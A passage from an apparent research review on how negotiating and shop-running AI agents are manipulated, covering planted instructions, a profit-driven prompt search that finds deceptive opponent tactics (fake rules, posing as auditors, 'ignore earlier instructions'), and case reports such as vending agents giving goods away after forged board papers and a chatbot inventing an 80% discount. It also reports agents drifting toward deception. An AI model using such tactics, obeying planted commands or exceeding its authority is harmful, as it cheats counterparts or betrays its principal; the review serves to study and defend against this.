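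Unlike those tests, *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) studied negotiation, and it provides the broadest figures for bargaining. It had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales on a person's behalf. Each of 252 situations was repeated with seven different counterpart tactics, and the counterpart's economic responses followed fixed rules. When the counterpart's message contained a planted instruction, the models followed it in 5 to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Obeying can hurt the person the agent represents. In a check with scripted agents, adding one sentence that disclosed that person's limit reduced the negotiated surplus from 0.70 to zero.

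The competition entry "Inject+Voss" also borrowed authority, by disguising its request as a system instruction. It claimed more value than any other entry in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis, which covered about 120,000 negotiations.

An agent that obeys an order to reveal its limit may still bargain for its principal, though from a weaker position, whereas an agent that accepts a new employer will judge every later offer by the wrong payoff. The figures for planted instructions measure the obedience that role reassignment depends on, but they don't isolate reassignment itself. The replay test suggested for flattery could isolate it if the compliment were replaced with a sentence telling the agent that it represents both parties. If the agent then accepted offers below its principal's reservation value whenever they raised the two sides' combined gain, the sentence would have changed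 whom the agent served.

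## Adversarial tests with opponents optimised for profit

Most of the counterparts described so far followed a single prompt and talked in their model's usual style. Someone with money at stake could try many approaches on the same agent and keep the profitable ones. Automating this process produces an optimised opponent, which can find weaknesses that ordinary opponents rarely expose.

Suppose one in 50 message styles makes an agent give up 45 more points than usual. Opponents who pick a style at random will earn only 0.9 more points on average, too few to notice among the normal variation in scores. But an opponent that tries 60 random styles has a 70% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it in every game. A good search does better than random picking because it builds on styles that have partly worked.

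In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and win with it too. A flaw like this can stay hidden in games against strong players, who have no reason to play so oddly.

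### Searching by profit alone

A separate team, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, brought the idea to language-model agents. (A red team attacks a system in order to test it.) Their opponent is GPT-5.2, which starts with a plain prompt containing the rules of a game, its private value, the format for moves and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. The target agent has the same kind of prompt, which never changes. The search then runs as follows:

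1. The program writes three variants of each opponent prompt, changing how the opponent talks but not the format of its moves.
2. Each variant plays several games against the target.
3. The program ranks the variants by their average profit.
4. The four most profitable variants replace the previous prompts, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.
5. The most profitable prompt of the last round becomes the optimised opponent.

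With these settings, the program tries at most about 60 prompts. It has to play against the target repeatedly, but it needs no access to the target's internals, no list of attacks and no judge model to read the transcripts. It keeps any profitable prompt, whether the prompt relies on hard bargaining, a lie or a planted command.

A search like this also favours prompts that did well by chance. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), which examines tests of sales agents, reran the cases with the largest effects and found that the effects changed in size and even in direction. Wang and colleagues deal with this problem by playing 20 new games with the winning prompt and 20 with the original one.

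Telling an agent to pursue profit doesn't have the same result. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, a seller told to do this asked more questions about what the buyer would pay, but earned 33.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for a seller with a standard prompt. The test used only three customer profiles, so it doesn't establish that such instructions reduce profit, but it is a reason not to treat an aggressive prompt as a substitute for a search.

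### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game of Wang and colleagues, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100. If they agree, each pays a cost of 30 out of its share. Otherwise, both get nothing and pay nothing. A deal therefore creates a surplus of 40, and either player should refuse a share below 30.

| Opponent's share | Target's share | Opponent's profit | Target's profit |
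|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 65 | −25 |

In any deal, the two profits add up to 40, so if the opponent makes more than 40, the target has accepted a deal worse than walking away. The next table gives the opponent's average profit before and after the search.

| Target | Ordinary opponent | Optimised opponent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 |
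| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 |

All six targets ended up near an even split against the ordinary opponent, so that test gave no reason to prefer one to another. The optimised opponents separated them by 26 points. GPT-OSS-120B apparently accepted 5 out of 100 in all 20 of its games, since the 95% interval around the opponent's average has zero width.

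GPT-5.2 must have accepted losing deals in some games, even though its average of 39.1 is just under 40. The interval around that average runs from about 25 to 53, and scores that never exceeded 40 could not vary that much and still average 39.1. Other games must have left the opponent with little or no profit.

### Three more games

The other games each have one set of values:

- In the auction, an item is worth 30 to each of two bidders. Each makes one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
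- In the trade, a seller with a cost of 40 haggles with a buyer who values the good at 80. In the printed messages, the opponent is the buyer and wants to rent a computer chip for a day.
- In the joint project, two players each gain 70 if their secret contributions total at least 100. Otherwise, they get their money back.

| Game | Ordinary opponent's profit, by target | Optimised opponent's profit, by target |
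|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 20 to 22 | 39 to 65 |
| Auction | 4 to 14 | 17 to 29 |
| Trade | 18 to 29 | 37 to 60 |
| Joint project | 15 to 21 | 30 to 70 |

The search raised the opponent's profit in all 24 combinations of game and target. In the trade and the joint project, a profit above 40 again means that the target lost money. As a seller, GPT-OSS-120B sold the chip for 20 or less on average, at most half its cost. In the joint project, it paid the entire 100, although the project was worth only 70 to it.

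In the auction, by contrast, a losing bidder pays nothing, so the harm is a missed gain. The optimised opponent beat GPT-OSS-120B with an average bid below 1 for an item worth 30, although GPT-OSS-120B could usually have made a profit of 28 by bidding 2.

### What the optimised opponents wrote

Wang and colleagues grouped the optimised opponents' messages by similar wording and had a language model name the groups. Several of the most striking groups relied on false claims about the rules. For example, an opponent in the ultimatum game might claim that the display swaps the two players' shares, so an offer of 5 is really an offer of 95. Other opponents posed as a test supervisor, an auditor or a compliance office, and warned that haggling would lose points or that prices outside an approved range would trigger an audit. Some invented technical limits, such as a system that resets high bids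 to zero or reliably records only the first contribution. Others created urgency by saying that a rival offer was about to expire.

Some of the groups aren't deceptive, such as proposals for an even split and polite exchanges of concessions. The groups describe how the messages are worded. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each kind appeared or how much it earned, so it's unclear which messages did the most damage.

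That gap matters for their conclusion that the opponents did not rely mainly on planted commands. Their printed examples cover 21 groups, and in six the opponent tells the target outright to ignore its earlier instructions or strategy. A filter for suspicious commands might therefore stop some of these attacks, but it would be less likely to catch a false explanation of the scoring, which reads like a helpful clarification.

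### Beliefs about the rules

Each of these claims changes something the target takes to be true:

| Claim | What the target gets wrong |
|---|---|
| The display swaps the two shares | How much it would receive |
| Haggling lowers your score | What refusing would cost it |
| High bids count as zero | Which moves are open to it |
| A rival offer expires today | How likely the opponent is to leave |

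None of them needs a generous target. A purely selfish agent, with α = β = 0 in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, should refuse an offer of 5 out of 100 because accepting would give it −25. But if it believes that the display swaps the shares, it expects 65 and accepts.

A stronger concern for fairness can't explain such a deal either. An agent that understood the offer would expect a profit of −25 against the opponent's 65, and the formula subtracts a further penalty for being behind, so refusing is better for any α of zero or more. But an agent that had come to serve both sides would accept knowingly, because the combined profit is 40 with a deal and zero without one. The profits alone can't rule this out, although the messages suggest that a false belief is the more likely explanation.

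Some tactics change more than the agent's beliefs. An opponent posing as a test supervisor may lead the agent to care about its supposed grade instead of its principal's money, which is closer to a change in whom it serves. In one auction message, the opponent suggested that both sides keep their bids near 15, then bid 20 itself. A selfish target that believed the message would bid slightly more than 15, and a cooperative one would bid 15 because the other side had offered restraint, so both would lose.

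A seller whose agent accepts 20 for something that cost 40 loses 20, whether the agent wanted to help the buyer or misunderstood the scoring. The cause does affect what might prevent the loss. An agent can check a claim about its own payoff against the rules it started with, but it can't use a similar check to decide how much a buyer's hardship should count.

Other researchers class such claims as lies. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, has a judge model count a statement as a lie if it asserts a false rule or limit, but not if it is an aggressive offer or a vague remark about a tight budget. By that standard, the story about swapped shares is a lie and an opening demand of 76 out of 100 isn't. The profit search doesn't make this distinction. Its profit figure measures what the target's principal lost, whereas a judge that knows the true rules can establish whether an opponent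 cheated.

### Why ordinary requesters seemed to matter so little

The same target that gave an ordinary GPT-5.2 no more than an even split gave 95 out of 100 to an optimised one. These results seem to conflict with the fundraising tournament of Sadab and colleagues, where the requester's identity explained only 2% of the variation in what holders gave away. That finding suggests that an attacker gains little by rephrasing a request.

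A variance share depends on which opponents take part, and the tournament had no optimised requesters. When the 12 averages in the ultimatum table are split up in the same way as the tournament's results, switching from an ordinary to an optimised opponent accounts for 84% of the variation between them, the target's identity for 8% and the matchup for another 8%. The 84% isn't a general result either, because it comes from choosing two very different opponents.

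The rules also differed, because Sadab and colleagues forbade deception, which ruled out most of the tactics that the profit search found. They acknowledge that optimised requesters could take a larger share.

After a small model learned to imitate 595 turns by requesters who had succeeded in raising money, its average takings rose from 44% to 68% of the holder's money. Against a holder trained on refusals, it got only 2%. The requester had copied appeals that worked on other holders, and nobody had searched for a message that would work on this one, so the result doesn't show that a firm holder can resist every requester.

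Target models still differ greatly in how much they give up to an optimised opponent. GPT-5.2 gave up the least in three of the four games, and GPT-OSS-120B gave up the most in all four.

Tests with hand-written hostile opponents can be reassuring for the same reason as the tournament. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), which has agents write and carry out contracts, reports that models retaliated in at least 89.5% of the relevant games against an opponent that always defected immediately, and describes them as "fairly robust to exploitation". But an opponent that defects immediately is easy to recognise.

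A buyer's results can vary widely even when researchers choose the sellers' characters in advance. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against sellers who begged, insulted them or refused to budge. As the buyer, GPT-5.4 got a bargaining score of 0.42 against the begging seller, 0.14 against the insulting one and 0.02 against the stubborn one.

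### Other searches for profit

The training experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues comes closest to replicating the result. They trained a seller against a fixed buyer by running 16 attempts at each sale, ranking them by profit and reinforcing the better ones. The more aggressive of their two trained sellers reduced the buyer's average share of the surplus from 63% to −3%, although the deal rate fell by 28 percentage points. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that an opponent selected only for profit can push an agent past its own limit.

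The two studies disagree about how this happens, since the trained agents caused harm through prices while their wording stayed bland. This may be partly because training penalised the seller for departing from its original behaviour, whereas a prompt search can change the wording freely.

Deception does appear in other experiments that reward results. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for a client's contract and then rewrote their own instructions based on the outcome. With deception allowed, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and its false claims became more frequent. Agents that received no guidance about honesty also drifted toward deception. Allowing deception without revision produced more false claims but hardly any more wins. However, revision refined an existing habit, since the agents made at least one false claim in 84% or more of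 their single proposals before they revised anything.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a negotiator by reinforcement learning. The most consistent change in its strategy was that it conceded more selectively, but it also began citing market prices that it had made up, since its environment supplied none. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model only to persuade can also produce misaligned behaviour that nobody asked for.

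Such a search may happen without anyone setting it up. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the prompts of trading agents changed at random and the market determined which survived. The agents evolved toward undesirable behaviour, although no one had specified a goal and they had no information that they were under selection. Companies that copy whichever sales agent earns the most could produce a similar effect without intending to.

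### Limits of the evidence

Twenty games per condition are enough to detect differences as large as those that Wang and colleagues found, but the games are nearly identical, which is a more serious limit. The opponent repeats one prompt, and the costs and values never vary, so a prompt may be fitted to those numbers. Only GPT-5.2 played the opponent. If each search ran only once, some of the difference between targets may also be due to chance in the search.

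The study also excludes games in which a player's output was not a valid move. Many of the opponents' messages include instructions to reply in an odd format, which could lead a target to garble its answer, so the averages may omit some failed attacks.

The targets' prompts gave them unusually little guidance. Each prompt contained only the rules, the target's private value, the format for moves, an instruction to maximise its payoff and a light reminder that it didn't need to reveal private information. Short rules that Wang and colleagues drew from the worst games stopped most of the same attacks. The targets also couldn't ask a principal or consult an independent source. Because they really were in a test, a message from a supposed test supervisor was more plausible to them than it would be to an agent in a real sale.

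Some agents also accept losing deals without any optimised opponent. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet agent that tried to accept offers below its cost or above its value, although it knew its own cost or value, and a safeguard blocked the trades. In the ultimatum game, the ordinary opponent is a control for such mistakes. It earned only about 20 on average against every target, so mistakes alone can't explain the much higher profits after the search.

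Other limits suggest the danger could be greater than the figures indicate. Long and colleagues argue that an optimiser tends to settle on pressure and mild deception because these tactics are easy to find, even if better strategies exist. A search of about 60 prompts could easily stop at those tactics, and a longer search might earn more.

Wang and colleagues tested each optimised opponent only on the target it had practised against. The attack on KataGo also worked on other Go programs without further training. If prompts found against one language-model agent also work on others, a counterpart could practise on an agent it runs itself and meet the real agent only once.

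## Case reports of agents that ran shops and traded

Since 2025, a few trials have put agents in charge of real stock, and some businesses have found out what terms their own chatbots would accept. Concessions in these settings can lose real money, unlike accepting 5 points out of 100 in an ultimatum game.

### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial that the company ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm. For about a month in 2025, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under its prompt, the agent owned a vending machine, had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

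The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave in much more easily on price. Employees cajoled it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many other customers use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

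The agent also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. With the discount, an item bought for $2 and priced at $2.50 would sell for $1.88. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed warmly and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Persuasion was only one reason the shop lost money. The steepest fall in its value came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which the agent resold at a loss. Customers' enthusiasm prompted the purchase, but the agent quoted prices without looking up the cost, so it might have lost money even if nobody had haggled. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. These mistakes make it hard to say how much of the loss the customers' messages caused. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model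 too willing to grant requests, which is close to Li and Shi's explanation for disloyal agents.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told CBS News that a member of his team had tricked the agent out of $200 by falsely saying that it had already committed to a discount. Such a claim was hard for the agent to check, at least in the first phase, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once and the agent depended on its own notes.

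### More tools and a supervisor

Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) covers the following months, when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent a customer database, a way to collect payment before ordering, and constant access to what each item had cost. Anthropic also prompted it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It gave the shopkeeper sales targets and could approve its financial decisions.

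Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After the supervisor arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the supervisor tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price. It refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of the supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. The company gives more credit to the required price checks, which made quotes higher and more realistic.

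The 80% fall probably overstates how much firmer the agent became. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months, and employees were growing tired of pressing for deals. If customers ask for fewer discounts, an agent will grant fewer even if it is no firmer than before. To settle this, we would need the share of customers' requests that the shopkeeper granted before and after the changes, which Anthropic doesn't give.

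Employees had moved on to other tricks. During a vote on a name for the supervisor, one claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. The agent believed this, and when the same employee proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. Staff had to give the job back to the supervisor. The trick cost no money, but the chief executive was the one who could approve discounts.

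In another case the customer didn't need to lie or apply pressure. An engineer asked to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The supervisor agent, which was there to catch bad deals, called the idea brilliant, and both agents were ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Then another employee mentioned that a US law of 1958 bans this kind of contract.

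### The Wall Street Journal's machine

Anthropic offered the shopkeeper agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom as the novelty wore off in its own offices. The agent ran there for three weeks in late 2025. Joanna Stern, the journalist who hosted and stocked the machine, described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with no locks or sensors, so payment depended on customers' honesty. The first version of the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model. It followed the rules strictly while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. Stern then let nearly 70 journalists into the channel.

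| Who | What they told the agent | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Katherine Long, investigations reporter | It was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in a basement at Moscow State University | After hours and more than 140 messages, it declared a giveaway, meant to last a day |
| Rob Barry, director of data journalism | It was breaking an invented Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity, and had to stop charging | It cut every price to zero |
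| Long again, with the second version | Forged papers recorded a board's decision to suspend the supervisor's powers and all for-profit sales | It relayed this to the supervisor, which gave in, and everything was free again |

Long's Soviet story is the clearest case of role reassignment in these trials, and it took far longer than most experiments allow. Sakhawat and Sadab's fundraising tournament and Wang and colleagues' ultimatum game both stopped after ten turns, and this agent might have appeared firm in a test that short. But the new role may not have caused the agent to give away goods. The agent called its giveaway an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which doesn't fit a Soviet character, and nobody tried 140 messages of ordinary pleading for comparison.

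Barry's invented rule came after the giveaway, so it worked on an agent that had already abandoned its prices once. Stern doesn't say how many messages Barry needed, or how many Long needed for her second attempt.

The forged papers are the most worrying of the three. They described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees, and they named people in the Slack channel as board members. If the papers had been genuine, the agent would have been right to obey them. It was wrong about who its principal was and what that principal wanted, and asking Andon Labs, which had set up the machine, would have exposed the forgery. The supervisor offered no protection because it got its information from the agent that had been fooled.

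Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent collapsed because its context filled up with instructions and conversation, making it easier to lose track of its goals. That may explain the first collapse, which came after days of argument, but it explains the second less well, since a convincing forgery could also fool an agent with an empty context. Graham added that this model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic sells to the public.

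By the end of the first collapse, the shop was more than 1,000 dollars in the red. The agent had bought a live fish, several bottles of wine and, supposedly for marketing, a PlayStation 5, all of which went to staff for free. Some retellings differ from Stern's account. The headline of Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* gives a smaller loss, which might be the correct figure after the newsroom returned the PlayStation. Slashdot also reports that the agent had an 80-dollar limit on purchases without approval. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit failed. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, describes the agent as Anthropic's most advanced model, which was not true of the version that did most of the buying.

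Anthropic and Andon Labs responded to the first collapse by switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adding the supervisor. For a while, the new model and the supervisor refused price cuts and special requests. Then Long returned with her papers, and Andon Labs later shut the machine down.

The journalists were unusual customers because Anthropic had invited them to test the agent, they had nothing to lose, and they shared a channel where each could see what had worked for the others. Few people would spend hours arguing with a vending machine for a packet of crisps, but a fraudster who expected to earn thousands might well argue with an agent for that long, or have a program do it.

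### Agents that traded with each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a person sending an agent to bargain with someone else's agent. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with 100 dollars to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking back with anyone, making 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

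Anthropic ran the same market four times and carried out the deals from only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants didn't know which run was real until they had answered a survey.

For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. With an average price of about 20 dollars, the weaker agent cost its principal roughly an eighth of the price. Anthropic cautions that Opus agents may also have found better trades to begin with. In a real market, the person with the weaker agent would bear this loss and probably wouldn't know it. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is even, so complaints from principals would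 not have revealed the difference.

The prices don't show whether the stronger agents argued more persuasively or held out for better numbers. One pair of sales offers limited evidence of how different sellers respond to a plea. A participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It told the seller's agent about the holes in its boots, wiped away a tear, and offered 55 dollars for an old folding bicycle listed at about 75, citing the tyres and a faulty latch. The two agents, both Opus, settled at 65. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer in another run, the price was 38. That fits the tournament finding that the agent holding the money or goods matters most, but it is only one comparison. No run tested Rowan's agent without the hard-luck story, and the worn tyres were a legitimate reason for a discount.

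Another agent, whose principal had let it buy itself a present for under 5 dollars, offered 3 dollars for the ping-pong balls, saying they were a gift to itself, Claude. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude" and agreed at once. The listing had no price, so it isn't clear that the seller lost anything. But any counterpart can claim to be a fellow Claude, and it would be easy to test whether that claim lowers a price.

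Instructions to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also set asking prices about 26 dollars higher. After Anthropic accounted for that, the gap was about 1 dollar, which was not distinguishable from chance. This seems at odds with the MIT competition, in which dominant agents claimed more value per deal. But Project Deal had only 69 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect. The market was also friendly. Anthropic did not design it to be adversarial, and one participant told his agent that he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler.

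### Chatbots that promised too much

Few cases outside these trials have been publicly documented. In the best-known early case, in 2023, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said, then got it to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for one dollar, though he never received the car.

A case from February 2026 is more relevant, because the customer seems to have used flattery. Hinojosa recounts it in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, drawing on a Reddit post by the owner of a small UK business. The owner's chatbot had no authority to offer discounts and, according to the owner, had answered customers' questions overnight for more than six months without trouble. Then a customer spent an hour with it, got it to show its skill with percentages, steered the conversation to discounts on an imaginary order and acted impressed. The chatbot made up a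 code for 25% off and eventually raised the discount to 80%.

The checkout rejected the discount code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than 8,000 pounds and wrote the code in the comments. If 8,000 pounds was the full price, honouring the code would have cost the owner 6,400 pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. This account comes anonymously from one side, and no court has ruled on the dispute. The effect of the compliments also can't be separated from that of the hour of steering.

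Hinojosa argues that such a promise should bind the business under apparent authority, the legal principle that a company answers for an agent it has led customers to trust, even when the agent exceeds its instructions. This protects customers who reasonably rely on what a chatbot says. The principle fits this case less well, because the customer spent an hour pushing for a larger discount and then saw the checkout refuse it.

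In the court case most often cited on this question, a customer asked a chatbot an honest question and believed its wrong answer, without trying to persuade it of anything. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* recounts that in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could book an ordinary ticket and claim a partial refund afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the man about 650 Canadian dollars, according to Business Law Today.

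The UK Competition and Markets Authority takes the same view of who is responsible. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it, and that breaking consumer law can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance covers fair treatment of customers but not customers who trick the agent.

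### Ordinary shoppers

These cases don't show how often counterparts win concessions from agents. The UK owner's report comes closest, with six months of no known problems and one bad hour, but the owner may have missed smaller concessions, and owners whose chatbots cause no trouble have little reason to post about them.

A low price also doesn't prove that an agent failed, because some merchants install haggling software on purpose. Fortune (2024) interviewed a customer who was surprised at how easily he got money off a mattress from one such bot, Nibble. He thought people would soon share guides to getting the best price. Nibble's founders recommend it for clearing stock and for expensive items, where a targeted discount can cost a shop less than a general sale. Whether the mattress seller lost anything depends on its reservation value, which only the seller knew.

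Andon Labs has since opened a shop where it could measure how often ordinary people talk an agent down. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where an agent named Luna handles hiring, stock and pricing. The shop has no price tags because its founders want customers to talk to the agent, so every sale begins with a conversation about price, often with a walk-in customer. Customers ask for prices through a telephone receiver, and the Shop! Association lists some steep ones, such as 28 dollars for a mug and 10 for a bar of soap. Andon Labs could measure how often customers bargain successfully by publishing each first quote beside the amount finally paid. Quoting some customers a price that the agent couldn't change would show how many would have paid it anyway.

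## Measurements of whether the preference changes or only the choice

When the shop agent in Anthropic's office gave away a tungsten cube, the chat log could show the customer's messages and the gift, but not the reason for it. The agent may have come to care more about the customer, believed something new about the cube, mistaken a request for an order, or made some other mistake. Asking the agent why doesn't settle the question, because the reasons a model writes down, including those in the holders' private notes in the fundraising tournament, may not have caused its choice.

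If a plea leads an agent to hand over 10 dollars it would otherwise have kept, experimenters can learn more by changing the situation after the conversation and checking whether the concession changes too.

| Why the agent gave | Follow-up test | What the agent should then do |
|---|---|---|
| It puts more weight on the counterpart's payoff | Make the gift worth 40 dollars to the counterpart, or only 2.50 | Give more readily at 40 and less at 2.50 |
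| It believes something new | Prove that the claim was false | Keep the money |
| It took the message as an instruction | Change the gift's worth in the same way | Give whatever the gift is worth |
| It made a careless mistake | Replay the same moment many times | Give in some replays and not in others |

The last test catches only random errors, because an agent that misunderstands the rules will make the same mistake in every replay. A hardship story can also lead an agent to give without changing any weight in its preferences. If the agent always cared a little about hungry families and now believes it is talking to one, it will think a dollar does more good than before, and it would stop giving if shown that the story was false. Giving that continues after the correction is better evidence of a changed weight.

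### Estimating preferences and errors together

Careless agents can look generous, since random choices sometimes give money away. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and errors from the same set of choices. They assume that an agent values an outcome as follows (with simpler symbols than theirs):

U = (1/B) · {m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − e · |X − Y| + v · E}

X is the agent's total earnings, Y is its partner's, E is the benefit or harm to the environment, and B is the 10 tokens that each player receives per round. The weights on money, inequality and the environment are m, e and v, and their sizes add up to 1. Altruism, a, runs from 0 to 1 and divides the money weight between the agent's earnings and its partner's.

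When the environment isn't at stake, this formula is the Fehr-Schmidt formula with β = e/m + a and α = e/m − a. It also covers agents who would give money to someone already better off, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out. If e is zero, an agent with a above 0.5 would hand over everything, so the formula can describe the fundraising holders who gave away more than half.

A second formula gives the probability that the agent picks a particular option:

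P = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full + ω · p_one] + ε/n

With probability ε, the agent lapses and picks one of its n options at random. Otherwise, it looks only one round ahead with probability ω (p_one) and plans to the end of the game the rest of the time (p_full). With either kind of planning, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ · q), where q is the option's value to the agent and λ is the agent's precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high λ it nearly always takes the best option. Further terms cover discounting of later rounds and a habit of repeating the last move.

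Consider two agents that care only about money, never lapse, and must either keep 10 tokens or give them all away.

| Agent | a | λ | Chance of giving | Chance of giving if the partner receives 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and careless | 0 | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| Mildly altruistic and consistent | 0.3 | 5 | 12% | 92% |

The two agents behave identically in the original decision. Only changing the gift's worth reveals the difference between them, so the method needs many decisions with different stakes.

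Abels and colleagues applied it to the Gemma, Muse and Qwen model families that Klingborg and colleagues had tested with norm claims. The models played three games with a scripted partner, and the prompt told them the partner's rule. The games involved paying into a public good, averting a shared loss and harvesting a shared resource. The models also completed 15 choice tasks, most of them standard tests of human preferences.

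With no instructions about what to value, the models seemed generous in the choice tasks, where they weighted their partner's payoff about as heavily as their own, but their altruism was close to zero in all three games. Their inequality weights were near zero in both settings. An experimenter who measured generosity with a questionnaire before a conversation and with a game afterwards could therefore find a large change that the conversation did not cause.

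Estimating preferences from games can detect changes that come from text. When Abels and colleagues wrote personas with an intended altruism of 0 or 1, the estimates averaged 0.05 and 0.93. Smaller differences were harder to recover. Personas with intended money weights of one third and one half had estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48, so the method could miss a modest effect of a counterpart's plea.

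Preferences and errors estimated in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its persona's intended preferences without error. This is some evidence that the estimates capture more than a habit specific to one game.

The same method could test a conversation:

1. The agent plays a large set of varied scenarios, and the experimenter estimates its preferences and errors.
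2. The agent plays the same scenarios again, this time with the counterpart's conversation in its context.
3. It plays them a third time after an irrelevant conversation of the same length.
4. The experimenter checks whether the choices after the counterpart's conversation are easier to predict with new preferences, or whether the old preferences with new error settings do just as well.

If the agent's old preferences predict its choices as well as new ones do, the conversation has made the agent more erratic but not more generous. Abels and colleagues made a similar comparison for their personas and found that letting the preferences change improved the predictions in every game.

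Nobody appears to have published such a test of a conversation's effect. It wouldn't be expensive, since Abels and colleagues used only about 1,400 short plays per game for each model and persona. Separating preferences from beliefs is harder. Their models were told the partner's rule, whereas an agent that has just heard a promise may expect more cooperation. Abels and colleagues warn that wrong expectations could distort the preference estimates. An experimenter could avoid this by using a dictator game or by disclosing the partner's rule after the conversation. Even then, more than one combination of preferences and errors may fit the same choices.

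### Arguments from norms and empathy

The most direct measurements of what a counterpart's arguments change use moral questions that don't involve money. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds, on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests where one model was willing to help and the other refused. Before and after the conversation, they asked the listener which of two positions it supported. Separately, they had it choose an action that implied a position, such as which tool to use.

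The persuader used one assigned technique at a time. Norm arguments are based on what most people think or will punish. In empathy arguments, the persuader asks the listener to see the matter from the perspective of those affected. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the listener's position changed.

| Listener | Norms: stated belief | Norms: action | Empathy: stated belief | Empathy: action |
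|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | 43.9 | 65.7 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.9 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 41.1 | 27.2 | 38.3 | 21.7 |

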